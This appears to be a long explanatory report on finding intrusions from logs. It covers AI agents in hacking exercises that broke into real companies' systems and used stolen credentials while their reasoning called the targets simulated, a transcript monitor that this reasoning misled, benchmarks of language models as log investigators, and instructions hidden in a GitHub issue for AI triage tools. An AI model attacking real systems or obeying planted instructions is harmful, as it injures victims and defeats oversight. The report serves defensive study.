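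The OSV entry dates from 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its review. Any company could therefore have searched its install output for the mlflow-ui package before anyone knew who had published it. The entry did not attribute the package to Anthropic's agent until 9 September. The transcript supplied the missing details, including what the model did with the stolen credentials.

When Anthropic published its July post, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had detected the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third. Later in the post, Anthropic writes that the affected organisations had not noticed, without excluding the third. In September it reported that it had notified everyone affected, including the victim of the fourth incident, but did not say whether that victim or the third organisation had noticed anything.

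At least one victim probably had evidence in its own records. The model in the Opus 4.7 incident found user accounts with names such as ctf@example.com while attacking the company, and Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left them. "CTF" stands for "capture the flag", the usual name for this kind of exercise. A search of the company's user list for recently created accounts could have revealed them.

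### When the agent's reasoning misleads the reviewer

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic based this on the models' written reasoning, which often described the systems that way. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the mlflow-ui run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or for about 1 per cent of its actions.

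The same reasoning also misled a monitor that Anthropic tested, which was based on Claude Opus 4.8 and read transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the mlflow-ui run and would probably have missed the incident, because it accepted the written claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

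Removing the reasoning would have hurt detection in another case, in which an internal research model broke into a company's systems and eventually wrote that the company was real. The monitor caught this incident, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. The commands and results alone did not trigger the monitor. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack.

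A reviewer could run the monitor twice on each transcript, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate any transcript that the monitor flags in either run. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would have taken about twice the compute and produced more false alarms.

### How language models read security logs

Few victims of an attack will see the attacker's transcript, but they have the process events, DNS logs and cloud records covered earlier, and language models can help them search those too. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) lists uses including sorting logs for initial review, summarising alerts and writing queries for search tools such as Splunk.

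A language model can filter logs by reading many entries or alerts and passing on the ones that seem worth investigating. It can also summarise a group of related alerts in a few sentences for a person to read. Finally, it can check the evidence in a draft report by comparing each claim with the log entries the report cites.

Having a model write queries is especially useful because one month of a large company's logs is far too long for it to read at once. An investigator might ask which machines contacted a certain domain in March, and the model writes the search. An agent can then continue by itself, taking a process ID from one result and searching for it in another log. The investigator should keep every query, because a badly written one may return nothing even though the evidence exists. Others can inspect and rerun saved queries, which give them much more to check than a summary does.

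### Questions about eight simulated attacks

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this kind of search. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs. They linked each security alert to the accounts, addresses and files listed in it. Each of the 589 test questions gives the model one alert as a starting point and asks for a detail connected to another alert, and the model has to query the database to find it.

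A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer can still earn partial credit if it contains intermediate steps from the expected solution:

score = Σ 0.4ᵏ

The sum is over the steps the model found, and k is the number of steps back from the answer. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.064. A model that found all three steps but gave the wrong answer would score 0.624.

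In the 2026 version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. The older GPT-4o scored 0.293. Because the scores include partial credit, Opus 4.5 answered at most about 61 per cent of the questions correctly, and probably fewer. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores likely understate what current models can do.

The test is also easier than a real search in one respect, because every question comes from activity that had already raised an alert. The scores therefore don't measure how well a model would find an attack that triggered none. The scoring also doesn't penalise guessing, since a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, whereas in a real investigation it could send people to the wrong machine.

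### Finding evidence and citing it

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that comes closer to an investigation. It has 56 simulated intrusions, built from published accounts of attacks, and 16.4 million log records, of which fewer than 0.07 per cent belong to the attacks. The agent receives three leads, only one of which comes from the attack, and isn't told which one. It then searches the logs and writes a report that cites specific records for each claim.

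The researchers decided in advance which records would be enough to establish each attack action. With full logs, 70.1 per cent of the actions needed at least two records. For example, showing that a web server created a file might take one record that process 417 created the file and another that process 417 was the web server.

This makes it possible to separate three causes of failure:

K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O)

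Across eleven models, the agents' searches returned enough evidence for an average of 44.3 per cent of the attack actions that the available logs could establish, and their reports cited enough evidence for an average of 25.0 per cent. At these rates, if an attack had 100 actions and the logs could establish 80, an agent would retrieve enough evidence for about 35 and cite enough for 20.

The 15 actions lost between searching and reporting are the easiest to recover, because the evidence is already in the agent's search results. A second model or a person could check those results for records the report left out.

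Total scores can also hide large changes. When the researchers removed the network logs and kept only records from the machines, citation coverage fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But the new reports lacked enough citations for 35.5 per cent of the actions that the earlier reports had covered, even though the remaining logs could still establish them. Newly covered actions made up for most of the loss. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because each condition used a separate run. Either way, two runs on the same attack can produce similar scores but rather different accounts, so it makes sense to run an agent more than once and combine the reports.

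### False alarms and long gaps

Language models do worse when they are the first filter for all the logs. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) tested several on detecting serious threats in logs. Qwen3-Next-80B caught 95.8 per cent of the threats but flagged 77.6 per cent of the harmless items. A majority vote of three models, including GPT-4o-mini, caught 70.8 per cent of the threats and flagged 12.0 per cent of the harmless items.

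The vote's reported accuracy implies that roughly a third of the test items were real threats, a far larger share than in real logs. At the same error rates, a review of 100,000 package installations, two of them malicious, would produce about 12,000 false alarms and miss at least one of the malicious installations about half the time. Some of the models were small or old, and current ones should do better, but they would need to reduce false alarms by a factor of hundreds to be usable this way. Anthropic's search avoided part of the problem by using a simple filter first.

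Some tests don't require models to search. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises CyberSOCEval, an earlier test, for relying mostly on multiple-choice questions. OrgForge-IT instead has models look for signs of a malicious employee in 51 days of raw records, reading seven days at a time. A seven-day window could miss an attack like the October one on LiteLLM, in which the malicious release came 11 days after the token theft. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) uses 25 incidents to investigate and a separate set of 135 alert scenarios that includes both real attacks and false alarms.

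### Invented links and planted instructions

A language model may also connect unrelated events. SherAgent, for example, sometimes named an entry point in cases that nobody could solve from the available records. Wang and colleagues limit one form of this error by allowing agents to cite only records that their searches returned, so an agent can't invent a record, though it can still misread one. Their coverage score counts only real attack actions, so it would not fall if the report also described events that never happened.

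The simplest precaution is to require a record identifier for every claim and have an ordinary program confirm that the record exists. A person then checks the links that matter most, such as the one between a malicious package and a stolen key. If the only evidence for a link is that two events happened at about the same time, the report should make that clear.

Attackers can also address the model that reads the text. In the UK institute's tests, an agent hid instructions in a GitHub issue so that people viewing the page would not see them. The instructions were for AI tools that sort such reports, and named Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Attackers could do the same in logs because they choose much of the text there, including file names, package descriptions and user agents. A model that reads "this activity is authorised" in a user agent might treat the request as less suspicious.

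Nobody has a complete defence against this. A company can limit the damage by giving the model read-only access to the logs and no access to the internet. It should also run plain text searches for known indicators, because planted instructions cannot influence those searches. Text addressed to an AI tool is suspicious in a field where it doesn't belong, so it is worth searching for too.

### The case for large searches and their cost

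The main argument for automated review is that there are too many transcripts for people to read. At one minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in two days, and the two victims it could reach had not known about them. Anthropic found these intrusions by searching stored records, whereas an accident or a live alert first exposed the attack in most of the cases described earlier. However, Anthropic had the attacker's own transcripts.

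Old transcripts can also make up for records that nobody kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged messages for about 50,000 people. Finding those messages later required going back to the raw transcripts.

Cost limits how thoroughly anyone can search. Suppose an average transcript contains 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and reading a million tokens costs $1. Reading all 481 million transcripts would cost about $9.6 million, while reading 9.2 million would cost $184,000. In a research test, Wang and colleagues used only ten of their 56 scenarios for the main comparisons to keep costs manageable.

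The first stage saves work but could miss relevant transcripts, because Claude never saw the ones it discarded. If a script read an outside address from a file and never printed it, the transcript might contain no sign of internet access.

### An unknown miss rate

The strongest objection to Anthropic's result is that nobody outside the company knows how many incidents its search would miss. The July search failed because it left out a whole set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered only when it had to assemble material for someone else. The wider search found all four known incidents, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The four were also similar, since all came from hacking tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

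Planted test cases would give a better estimate. The company could create a few hundred transcripts of simulated break-ins, mix them with the real ones and count how many the search finds. The cases should vary in length and type, and some should include reasoning in which the agent insists the targets are simulated, because such reasoning misled the monitor. People who don't run the search should write the cases. Anthropic's assessment reports no such test of the 481-million-transcript search, although the company did try its monitors on the known incidents.

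An independent investigation can find problems that the company didn't think to test for. According to The Decoder, METR thinks AI companies should record such incidents systematically and independent researchers should ideally investigate the worst ones. METR has also tested monitoring systems by looking for ways around them. Its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's in early 2026, and a METR employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both teams found new vulnerabilities.

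Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. This access could help METR check whether Anthropic missed anything, provided METR samples transcripts that the search cleared as well as those it flagged.

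METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it covers a different subject, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR's list of publications up to that date includes no report on the four incidents. The list also omits METR's August report on the Hugging Face intrusion, so the missing entry is weak evidence that METR had not published one.

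## Why the records are often missing

In August 2026 Anthropic could search transcripts from January because it had kept them, but a company investigating an attack several months old often finds that the data it needs is missing. The event may never have been recorded, or the record may lack the field that matters. A sampling rule may have discarded the record, the record may have expired, or the attacker may have deleted it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and storing logs for longer doesn't help if the event was never recorded.

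### Events that nobody recorded

Many training clusters run on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers across a group of machines. It can keep an audit log of requests to start, change or delete things on the cluster, but according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, it logs no events unless an administrator supplies a policy file listing what to record. If an attacker used a stolen token to start a mining program on a cluster without this file, there would be no audit record of the request.

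Reads of individual files in S3, which AWS doesn't log by default, are missing for the same reason. Google Cloud also leaves data access logs off by default for most of its services, and its *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that these logs can be quite large.

Short-lived build machines lose evidence too. They are deleted within minutes, and nobody records which processes a job ran unless the company starts a monitoring program at the beginning of each job. The job's printed output survives only because the service that hosts the pipeline stores it elsewhere.

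### Missing fields and discarded entries

Kubernetes can record requests at several levels of detail. At the "Metadata" level, an entry for a new training job gives the account, the time and the kind of object created, but not the request body, which contains the name of the container image. A reviewer can therefore see that an account created a job at 03:10, but not whether the job ran the company's training image or a cryptocurrency miner.

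A field can also be present but wrong. LiteLLM's *Audit Logs* explains that in gateway versions before 1.84.0, anyone allowed to make an administrative change could put another user's name in a request header, and the audit log would attribute the change to that user. For those versions, the hashed API key in the same entry is better evidence of who made the change.

Sampling removes whole entries. If the operator of a model server saves space by keeping full details of only one request in 100, a single request that exploits the server has a 99 per cent chance of leaving no detailed record. Even the harshest sampling test in SynthChain was milder, keeping 10 per cent of entries.

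Ray, a framework for spreading jobs across a cluster, drops some lines from its combined output by merging them. When many workers print similar messages within a few seconds, Ray shows the first, then one more with a count of the repeats. Ray's *Configuring Logging* adds that the comparison ignores words containing numbers. If 100 workers each reported a connection to a different network address, the combined output could shrink to two lines and omit 98 of the addresses. The full messages would still be in files on the workers' machines, if those machines still existed.

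Kubernetes may drop audit events when it is too busy. When it sends them to an outside server, its default settings allow about ten batches a second of up to 400 events each, or 4,000 events a second. A cluster producing 5,000 a second would fill the 10,000-event buffer in about ten seconds and then lose roughly a fifth of its events. Kubernetes counts export failures, so a reviewer should check that counter before relying on the log.

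### Records that expired

Some logs expire by size instead of date. One example is the logs of Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on many training clusters. By default, Amazon's HyperPod clusters start a new Slurm log file when the current one reaches 50 MB and keep two old ones, according to AWS's *Slurm log rotations*. Each log therefore holds at most about 150 MB, which covers 30 hours at 5 MB an hour. A job that fails in a loop and writes 100 MB an hour would reduce that to 90 minutes.

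Other logs are lost when a machine restarts or is removed. Ray writes its logs to a temporary folder on each machine, and a restart usually clears that folder. Ray's *Log Persistence* tells users to copy the logs elsewhere because Ray has no log storage of its own. Automatic scaling removes idle machines to save money, so logs are lost even sooner. In a post on Ray's forum, *A way to show GCP logs in the dashboard?*, a user complains that the system deletes the worker holding a job's logs as soon as that worker is idle.

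Turning on log collection after an alarm may be too late. Google Cloud's *Collect and view logs and metrics for Ray clusters* warns that on Google's Kubernetes service, collection covers only Ray workers created after it is turned on. It omits workers that were running during the attack, so an investigator should copy their logs by hand before anyone restarts them.

### Records that the attacker deleted

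The attacker behind LiteLLM's malicious October release deleted the records of the build runs, but GitHub's own records showed the deletions. An attacker has a better chance of hiding when the log is on the system they broke into. LiteLLM's gateway keeps its audit log in its own database, so somebody with permission to change that database could create a new key and then delete the entry that recorded it. An attacker who controls a Ray worker can also delete the files in its temporary folder.

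AWS's basic event history is harder to tamper with than a trail, which is a longer-lasting log that a customer can set up. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes the history as immutable and separate from any trail. An attacker with enough access can switch off a trail, but doing so creates an event in the history.

Missing records are evidence of an attack if an attacker deleted them, but they may simply have expired. Before treating a gap as suspicious, a reviewer should check how old the missing records would be and what retention period applied to them.

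### Default settings

The table shows what customers get by default. The figures come from the pages already mentioned and from GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*, AWS's *Logging data events*, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* and guide to log storage.

| Record | On by default? | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
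| GitHub Actions output and run records | Yes | 90 days; adjustable up to 400 for private repositories and 90 for public ones |
| AWS CloudTrail event history | Yes, for management events | 90 days |
| Reads and writes of files in S3 (CloudTrail data events) | No | Set by the customer |
| Google Cloud administrative activity | Yes | 400 days, fixed |
| Google Cloud data access | No, except for BigQuery | 30 days; adjustable from 1 to 3,650 |
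| Kubernetes audit log | No | Set by the administrator |
| Ray logs | Yes | Usually until the machine restarts or stops; many files also rotate at 512 MB, with up to five old copies |
| LiteLLM gateway audit log | Only with an enterprise licence | In the gateway's database, with optional export |

The Kubernetes row applies to clusters that a company runs itself. Cloud providers that run Kubernetes for their customers choose their own settings.

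Some records marked "yes" are less useful than they look. AWS's event history covers one account and one region at a time, so tracing a stolen key across 10 accounts and 15 regions takes 150 searches. LiteLLM's audit log records changes to keys, teams, users and models, but not requests made with a stolen key.

### A package installed 140 days ago

Suppose a company installed a malicious version of LiteLLM on 24 March 2026 and first investigated on 11 August, the month in which CloudSEK published its dataset. The installation was then 140 days old, counting 7 days left in March, 30 in April, 31 in May, 30 in June, 31 in July and 11 in August. A record still exists if:

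date of search − date of event ≤ retention period

Under GitHub's default 90-day retention, the job's output expired on 22 June, 50 days before the company looked for it. The oldest output it could still read was from 13 May. AWS's event history for 24 March also expired on 22 June. Google's data access logs, if the company had turned them on, would have expired on 23 April. Only Google's record of administrative activity would have remained available, until 28 April 2027.

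In August the company could still have listed the jobs that ran on 24 March, because GitHub at the time kept run records for more than 400 days, even after deleting the jobs' output. The list would not have shown which jobs installed LiteLLM, but the company could have replaced the credentials of every job that ran during the exposure window.

That fallback weakened on 1 October 2026, when run records began to expire on the same schedule as the output, as GitHub announced in *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026). A careful script that searches pipeline output would report 60 expired logs as unreadable, but it cannot count runs that GitHub no longer lists. To notice the gap, the searcher has to compare the oldest listed run with the start of the exposure window.

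Raising the retention period after hearing of an attack doesn't preserve a company's existing records for longer, because GitHub applies the new setting only to new records. The company has to download the old ones before they expire. Even the 400-day maximum would not cover all of the second ShadowRay campaign, which may have run for about 14 months before anyone exposed it.

### The 2023 theft of US government email

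In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access tokens. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

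The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June because its staff had written a rule to flag unusual entries in a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when a person or program opens messages in a mailbox. At the time, Microsoft provided this log only to customers with its more expensive licences. In a joint advisory that July, the US cyber security agency CISA and the FBI wrote that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity. A victim with a cheaper licence could have searched all its records and found no sign of the intrusion.

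Microsoft responded to criticism in July 2023 by promising more detailed logs, including this one, to customers with standard licences at no extra charge. In October it raised the default retention period for standard audit logs from 90 to 180 days, enough to cover the 140-day example.

Expired records also hampered Microsoft's own investigation. In September 2023, the company suggested that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, which the attackers later took from an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it no longer had logs showing this theft because of its retention policies. In March 2024, it added that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The review board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

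### The federal logging rule

After the SolarWinds attack, the White House budget office tried to solve the problem by requiring federal agencies to keep far more logs. Under memorandum M-21-31, issued in August 2021, agencies had to keep most types of log searchable for 12 months and archived for another 18. They had two years to reach the highest of four logging levels. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, checked 23 of them in 2023, three had reached it, three were at the basic level, and 17 were at level zero, defined in the memorandum as "not effective".

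The budget office withdrew the rule on 22 May 2026. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, argues that keeping vast quantities of logs with no clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The replacement, M-26-14, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. It also replaces the long list of required logs with 11 tasks that logs must support, such as working out which data an incident affected. Splunk points out that agencies can now drop low-value sources if they still meet the memorandum's objectives.

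The new memorandum contradicts itself on how long logs must be searchable. Its minimum requirements specify six months, but level three of its maturity model, the highest level with a deadline, requires three months. Level four requires six months but has no deadline. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still fall short of the stated minimum. In the 140-day example, an agency at level three would have the logs but might have to restore them from an archive before searching them.

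The deadlines run from the release of CISA's technical guidance, which Edwards (2026) reported on 24 August. Agencies had to submit their logging plans by about late November 2026, must reach level one by late December, and have until summer 2027 to reach level three.

The case for the change is reasonable, because a 30-month rule that most agencies fail to follow provides less evidence than a 12-month rule they do follow. However, a year is still too short for some intrusions, and a lack of staff and money may have caused the poor results under the old rule as much as the retention period did.

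### The case against logging everything

The usual objection to logging every file read is cost. Suppose a training set has 10 million image files, a training run reads each one 50 times, and the cloud provider charges $1 per million logged events. Logging the reads from one run would cost $500, not including storage and search. Nearly all of the entries would record normal reads by the training program.

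Cost is a much weaker reason for not keeping pipeline output. A company that runs 2,000 jobs a day, each printing 5 MB, produces about 3.7 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's output costs roughly $73 a month. Loading the same text into a SIEM could cost far more, but a reviewer who needs it only once can search it in cheap storage.

Privacy is a more serious concern for AI services because their logs can contain everything customers typed. A prompt may include a medical history or a company's source code. Keeping these logs longer gives a thief or a curious employee more to read.

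Logs can also expose the credentials that an investigator is trying to protect. On 18 March 2026, six days before the malicious releases, LiteLLM published an incident report on this problem in its gateway. Operators can add checks to the gateway, called guardrails, that inspect requests and answers. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway logged it, including the Authorization header and its plain-text API key. The keys could then appear in the spending logs that administrators read and in traces sent to outside monitoring tools.

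LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.82.3 and told affected users to upgrade and replace any exposed keys. Anyone who upgraded to the newest version on one particular morning the following week would have installed the malware instead.

The gateway had leaked in this way before. Aikido (2024) describes an earlier flaw that put raw requests, which could include authorisation headers, into the spending logs. Intruder lists another in version 1.44.9, which masked only the first five characters of each API key. After a break-in, operators should therefore also replace any keys that were in logs the attacker could read.

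### What to keep, and where

Companies can reduce the cost by logging only the events most likely to matter. AWS lets customers choose which storage folders and kinds of request to log. In the image example, if the company logged only writes, it would pay $10 when it first uploaded the files and little afterwards. It could then detect someone changing the training set, but not someone copying it. The company could also log reads by every account except the training program's, but it would then have no record of a thief reading the files with that account's stolen credentials.

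Excluding systems from logging is risky because attackers may start with less important systems. Google Cloud suggests that customers can probably exclude data access logs in development projects. That saves money, but poisoned packages often reach development machines and build pipelines first. A better rule is to exclude only systems that hold neither valuable data nor credentials that work elsewhere.

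Redaction removes sensitive text before storage. It is safer to list the fields a program may record and drop everything else, because a list of forbidden fields will miss secrets in unexpected places. Braintrust, which makes a monitoring tool for AI applications, adopted a list of allowed fields after its LiteLLM add-on stored customers' credentials. Upgrading the add-on did not clean the old traces, so customers still had to replace the credentials in them.

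Logging only an approved list of fields can also omit one that an investigator will need. For API keys, storing a hash is a good compromise. The investigator can hash a stolen key and search the log for the result, but someone who reads the log cannot recover the key, because a long random key is too hard to guess.

Redaction code can also bring down the system it runs in. In August 2026, LiteLLM began passing its gateway's record of failed requests through a function that masks credentials. The function copied the record in a way that roughly doubled its size with every retry. In September, when a customer's model provider kept failing and a supporting database was also unreachable, one process reached 61 GB of memory and the gateway went down. The masking had worked on simpler data, so redaction code needs testing on the records it will handle.

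Storing records separately protects them from an attacker who controls the system that made them. LiteLLM can export its audit log to a different S3 bucket with its own credentials, which should allow the gateway to add files but not delete them. Google Cloud says its customers can permanently lock a log store so that nobody can delete it. An attacker can still stop new records from arriving, and may destroy any that the gateway has not yet sent.

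Locking also prevents the removal of data logged by mistake. If the gateway had exported plain-text keys to a locked store, the company could have replaced the keys but not removed them from the log. Customers' prompts would be worse, since they may include medical histories, which can't be replaced. A locked store is therefore better suited to administrative changes and lists of installed packages than to full requests.

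Those lists are also the records most worth keeping for a long time. If each of 2,000 daily jobs saved a 50-kilobyte list of the packages it installed, with their versions and hashes, the company would store about 37 GB a year, for less than a dollar a month. Adding the job's identifier, its start time, the digest of any image it built and the names of the credentials it could read would hardly change the total. With these records, the company could have identified on 11 August every pipeline job that installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 on 24 March, along with the credentials to replace.

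GitHub's new retention setting makes it harder to keep run records for long on GitHub itself. GitHub stores the records for free, but the same setting also controls how long it keeps output and build files, which it charges for. Public repositories, which include many widely used machine learning libraries, cannot keep any of these for more than 90 days. Their maintainers have to export the run records to keep them longer, which a small scheduled job can do every night.

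## What a search that finds nothing shows

If a company searches its surviving logs for a malicious release and finds no trace of it, the company may never have run the release, or it may have run it and the evidence is gone. The more likely the search was to find a compromise if there had been one, the more reassuring the result should be.

### The chance that remains

Let p be the chance, before the search, that an attacker compromised a system. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found the compromise. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the attacker got in and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or nobody got in, which has probability 1 − p. The chance of a compromise after a clean search is the first as a share of both:

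P(compromised | clean search) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

This assumes that reviewers correctly dismiss any false alarms, so that an uncompromised system always ends up with a clean result.

The detection probability has two parts. Coverage, c, is the share of relevant events for which a record was made and still exists. Recognition, r, is the chance that the search picks out an event that is in the records. Together, d = c × r. With p at 30 per cent and r at 0.9, the results are:

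| Coverage | Detection probability | Chance of compromise after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30% |
| 40% | 0.36 | 21.5% |
| 70% | 0.63 | 13.7% |
| 95% | 0.855 | 5.9% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 4.1% |

In the 40 per cent row, attackers compromised 300 of every 1,000 systems. The search finds 108 of those 300 and reports the other 892 systems as clean, although attackers compromised 192 of them.

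A company that knows which records are missing should calculate the chance of compromise for each machine instead of using average coverage. If 60 of its 100 build machines have no logs, the chance for those 60 stays at 30 per cent, because the search provides no information about them. For the 40 machines with logs, it falls to about 4 per cent. A script that treats missing logs as empty would report all 100 machines as clean.

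Both parts of d are often lower than people expect. SecurityBrief reported in August 2026 that Picus Security, which sells security testing, found that organisations logged 58 per cent of its simulated attacks but raised alerts for only 14 per cent. A search for one known release should do much better than general alert rules, but 0.9 is still optimistic for many searches. The SynthChain program recognised only 57 per cent of the attack steps for which the logs held clear evidence.

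People fail to recognise evidence too. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes a test in which CISA staff attacked two organisations with similar techniques. At one, security staff reviewed alerts that the attack had caused, couldn't work out who owned the system involved, and marked the alerts as a false positive. They were also receiving thousands of actual false positives. The other organisation isolated the first compromised machines within 20 minutes.

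### Logs that fail together

Searching a second log helps most when it is likely to reveal compromises that the first search missed. Suppose searching each of two logs has a 60 per cent chance of finding a compromise if one exists. If the searches fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 per cent, and finding nothing in either log reduces a 30 per cent chance of compromise to 6.4 per cent. If they always fail together, the second search adds nothing, and the chance of compromise falls only to 14.6 per cent.

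Logs can fail together for ordinary reasons. In the example of the package installed 140 days earlier, GitHub's job output and AWS's event history expired on the same day. A broken forwarding program or an attacker with administrator access can cause every log from a machine to be lost. Searching five logs for the same mistyped domain name will find nothing in any of them.

The search for an Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 shows how serious this mistake can be. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) later calculated how much weight this result deserved. They estimated that each beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 90 per cent chance of hearing a working beacon within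 range. The ships therefore had a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one beacon if each survived independently of the other, or 72 per cent if the beacons survived or failed together.

Both beacons apparently failed, and the wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. A team found it in April 2011, after searching for one week where the new calculations indicated. Welsh argues in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the team would not have found the wreck if it had treated the area as already cleared.

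A clean result should also make the searcher slightly more suspicious of the detector. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) recommends estimating the chance of a broken beacon and the location of the wreck together, and the same calculation works for logs. If the search with 95 per cent coverage also had a 10 per cent chance that logging had silently stopped before the attack, its overall detection probability would fall from 0.855 to about 0.77. After a clean search, the chance of a compromise would be 9 per cent instead of 5.9 per cent, and the chance that logging had stopped would rise from 10 to 13 per cent.

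### Estimating detection with harmless test events

A company can measure d by planting events and seeing whether its reviewers find them. For example, it could put a harmless, unusually named package that looks up a company-owned domain on its internal mirror and have 50 ordinary pipeline jobs install it. A few weeks later, reviewers who don't know which jobs were involved run their usual search. If records of 40 installations remain and the search finds 36 of them, coverage is 0.8, recognition is 0.9 and d is 0.72.

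By counting the two parts separately, the company can see what to fix. Here, a perfect search would find four more installations, while complete records would allow it to find about nine more at the current recognition rate.

Finding all 20 planted events doesn't show that d is 100 per cent, because 20 is a small sample. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 21/22, or about 95 per cent. Stone and colleagues also capped every sensor's detection probability at 0.9, because estimates from manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic in past searches.

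CISA (2023) describes a test at a large organisation whose security it considered mature. CISA's team carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response, and ten of them drew none, including the transfer of 1 GB of mock sensitive data to an outside system. Of the other three, antivirus software removed a malicious file, staff isolated a machine that was collecting account information, and four users reported a simulated ransomware attack. The test measured live response, so a later search of the logs might have found more than three of the actions, but only those the organisation had recorded.

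Logging may have changed since an attack five months ago, so tests run today may not show what a search of the older logs would miss. Reviewers can check this by searching those logs for something harmless that they know happened at the time. Suppose deployment records show that 50 jobs installed the numerical library NumPy on 24 March. If the same search method finds NumPy in the output of only 30, it would probably have missed about 40 per cent of the LiteLLM installations too. This check takes almost no effort and would also reveal a search pattern that does not match uv's output.

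Real attackers try to avoid detection, so these tests probably overestimate d. Planted events also tend to resemble attacks the tester already knows about. In a separate assessment, CISA (2024) found that an organisation's focus on known signs of attack had made it worse at detecting other techniques. A company that tests only its list of indicators does not learn how well it would detect those other techniques.

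### The chance before the search

p is usually harder to estimate than d, and general statistics help little. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SynthChain, cites Mandiant's finding that only 0.2 per cent of intrusions began with a supply chain compromise. That figure describes how intruders usually get in, so it is the wrong starting point for a company that knows it was downloading LiteLLM on the day of the attack.

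A company can make a better estimate from how it used the software. If it used LiteLLM only through the official container image, p for the March attack is close to zero. If it ran an unpinned installation while PyPI was serving the malicious versions, p for that job is close to one. Most companies that need a search are somewhere between these cases, where reasonable assumptions can give very different estimates.

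Suppose a company ran six jobs on 24 March that each installed the newest LiteLLM, but no longer knows what time they ran. PyPI served the malicious versions for about 152 minutes. If the jobs ran at random times over 24 hours, the chance that at least one ran in that period is 1 − (1 − 152/1,440)⁶, or 49 per cent. If they ran at random times between 08:00 and 16:00 UTC, when the company's engineers were at work, the chance is 90 per cent. If a search has a 0.855 probability of detecting a compromise, finding nothing would reduce the first figure to 12 per cent but the second only to 56 per cent.

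Writing the formula in terms of odds separates the two uncertainties:

odds after a clean search = odds before × (1 − d)

Whatever the value of p, a clean search cuts the odds of a compromise to about a seventh of their earlier value if d is 0.855, but only to about two thirds if d is 0.36. A reviewer should therefore report d alongside the result, so that managers, customers and insurers who disagree about p can each calculate the odds for themselves.

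### Substitutes for missing logs

When logs are missing, other records can answer some of the same questions, although most were made for a different purpose.

| Record | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Was the malicious file on this machine when the backup ran? | Misses machines that existed for minutes |
| Disk image | Which files are on the machine now, and which deleted ones can investigators recover? | Later activity overwrites deleted files |
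| Memory image | Which programs, connections and keys were in memory at the time of the copy? | A restart erases memory |
| File timestamps | When did a file appear or change? | An attacker can set them to any date |
| Billing records | Did a job run that day, and did an unusual amount of data leave? | Usually only hourly or daily totals |
| A provider's own logs | Did anyone use this key or certificate with the provider? | Cannot reveal a stolen key that nobody has used |
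| Registry records | When could anyone download the malicious release? | Rarely identify the company that downloaded it |
| Outside DNS data | Which numerical address did the attacker's domain have that day? | Usually does not identify who looked it up |

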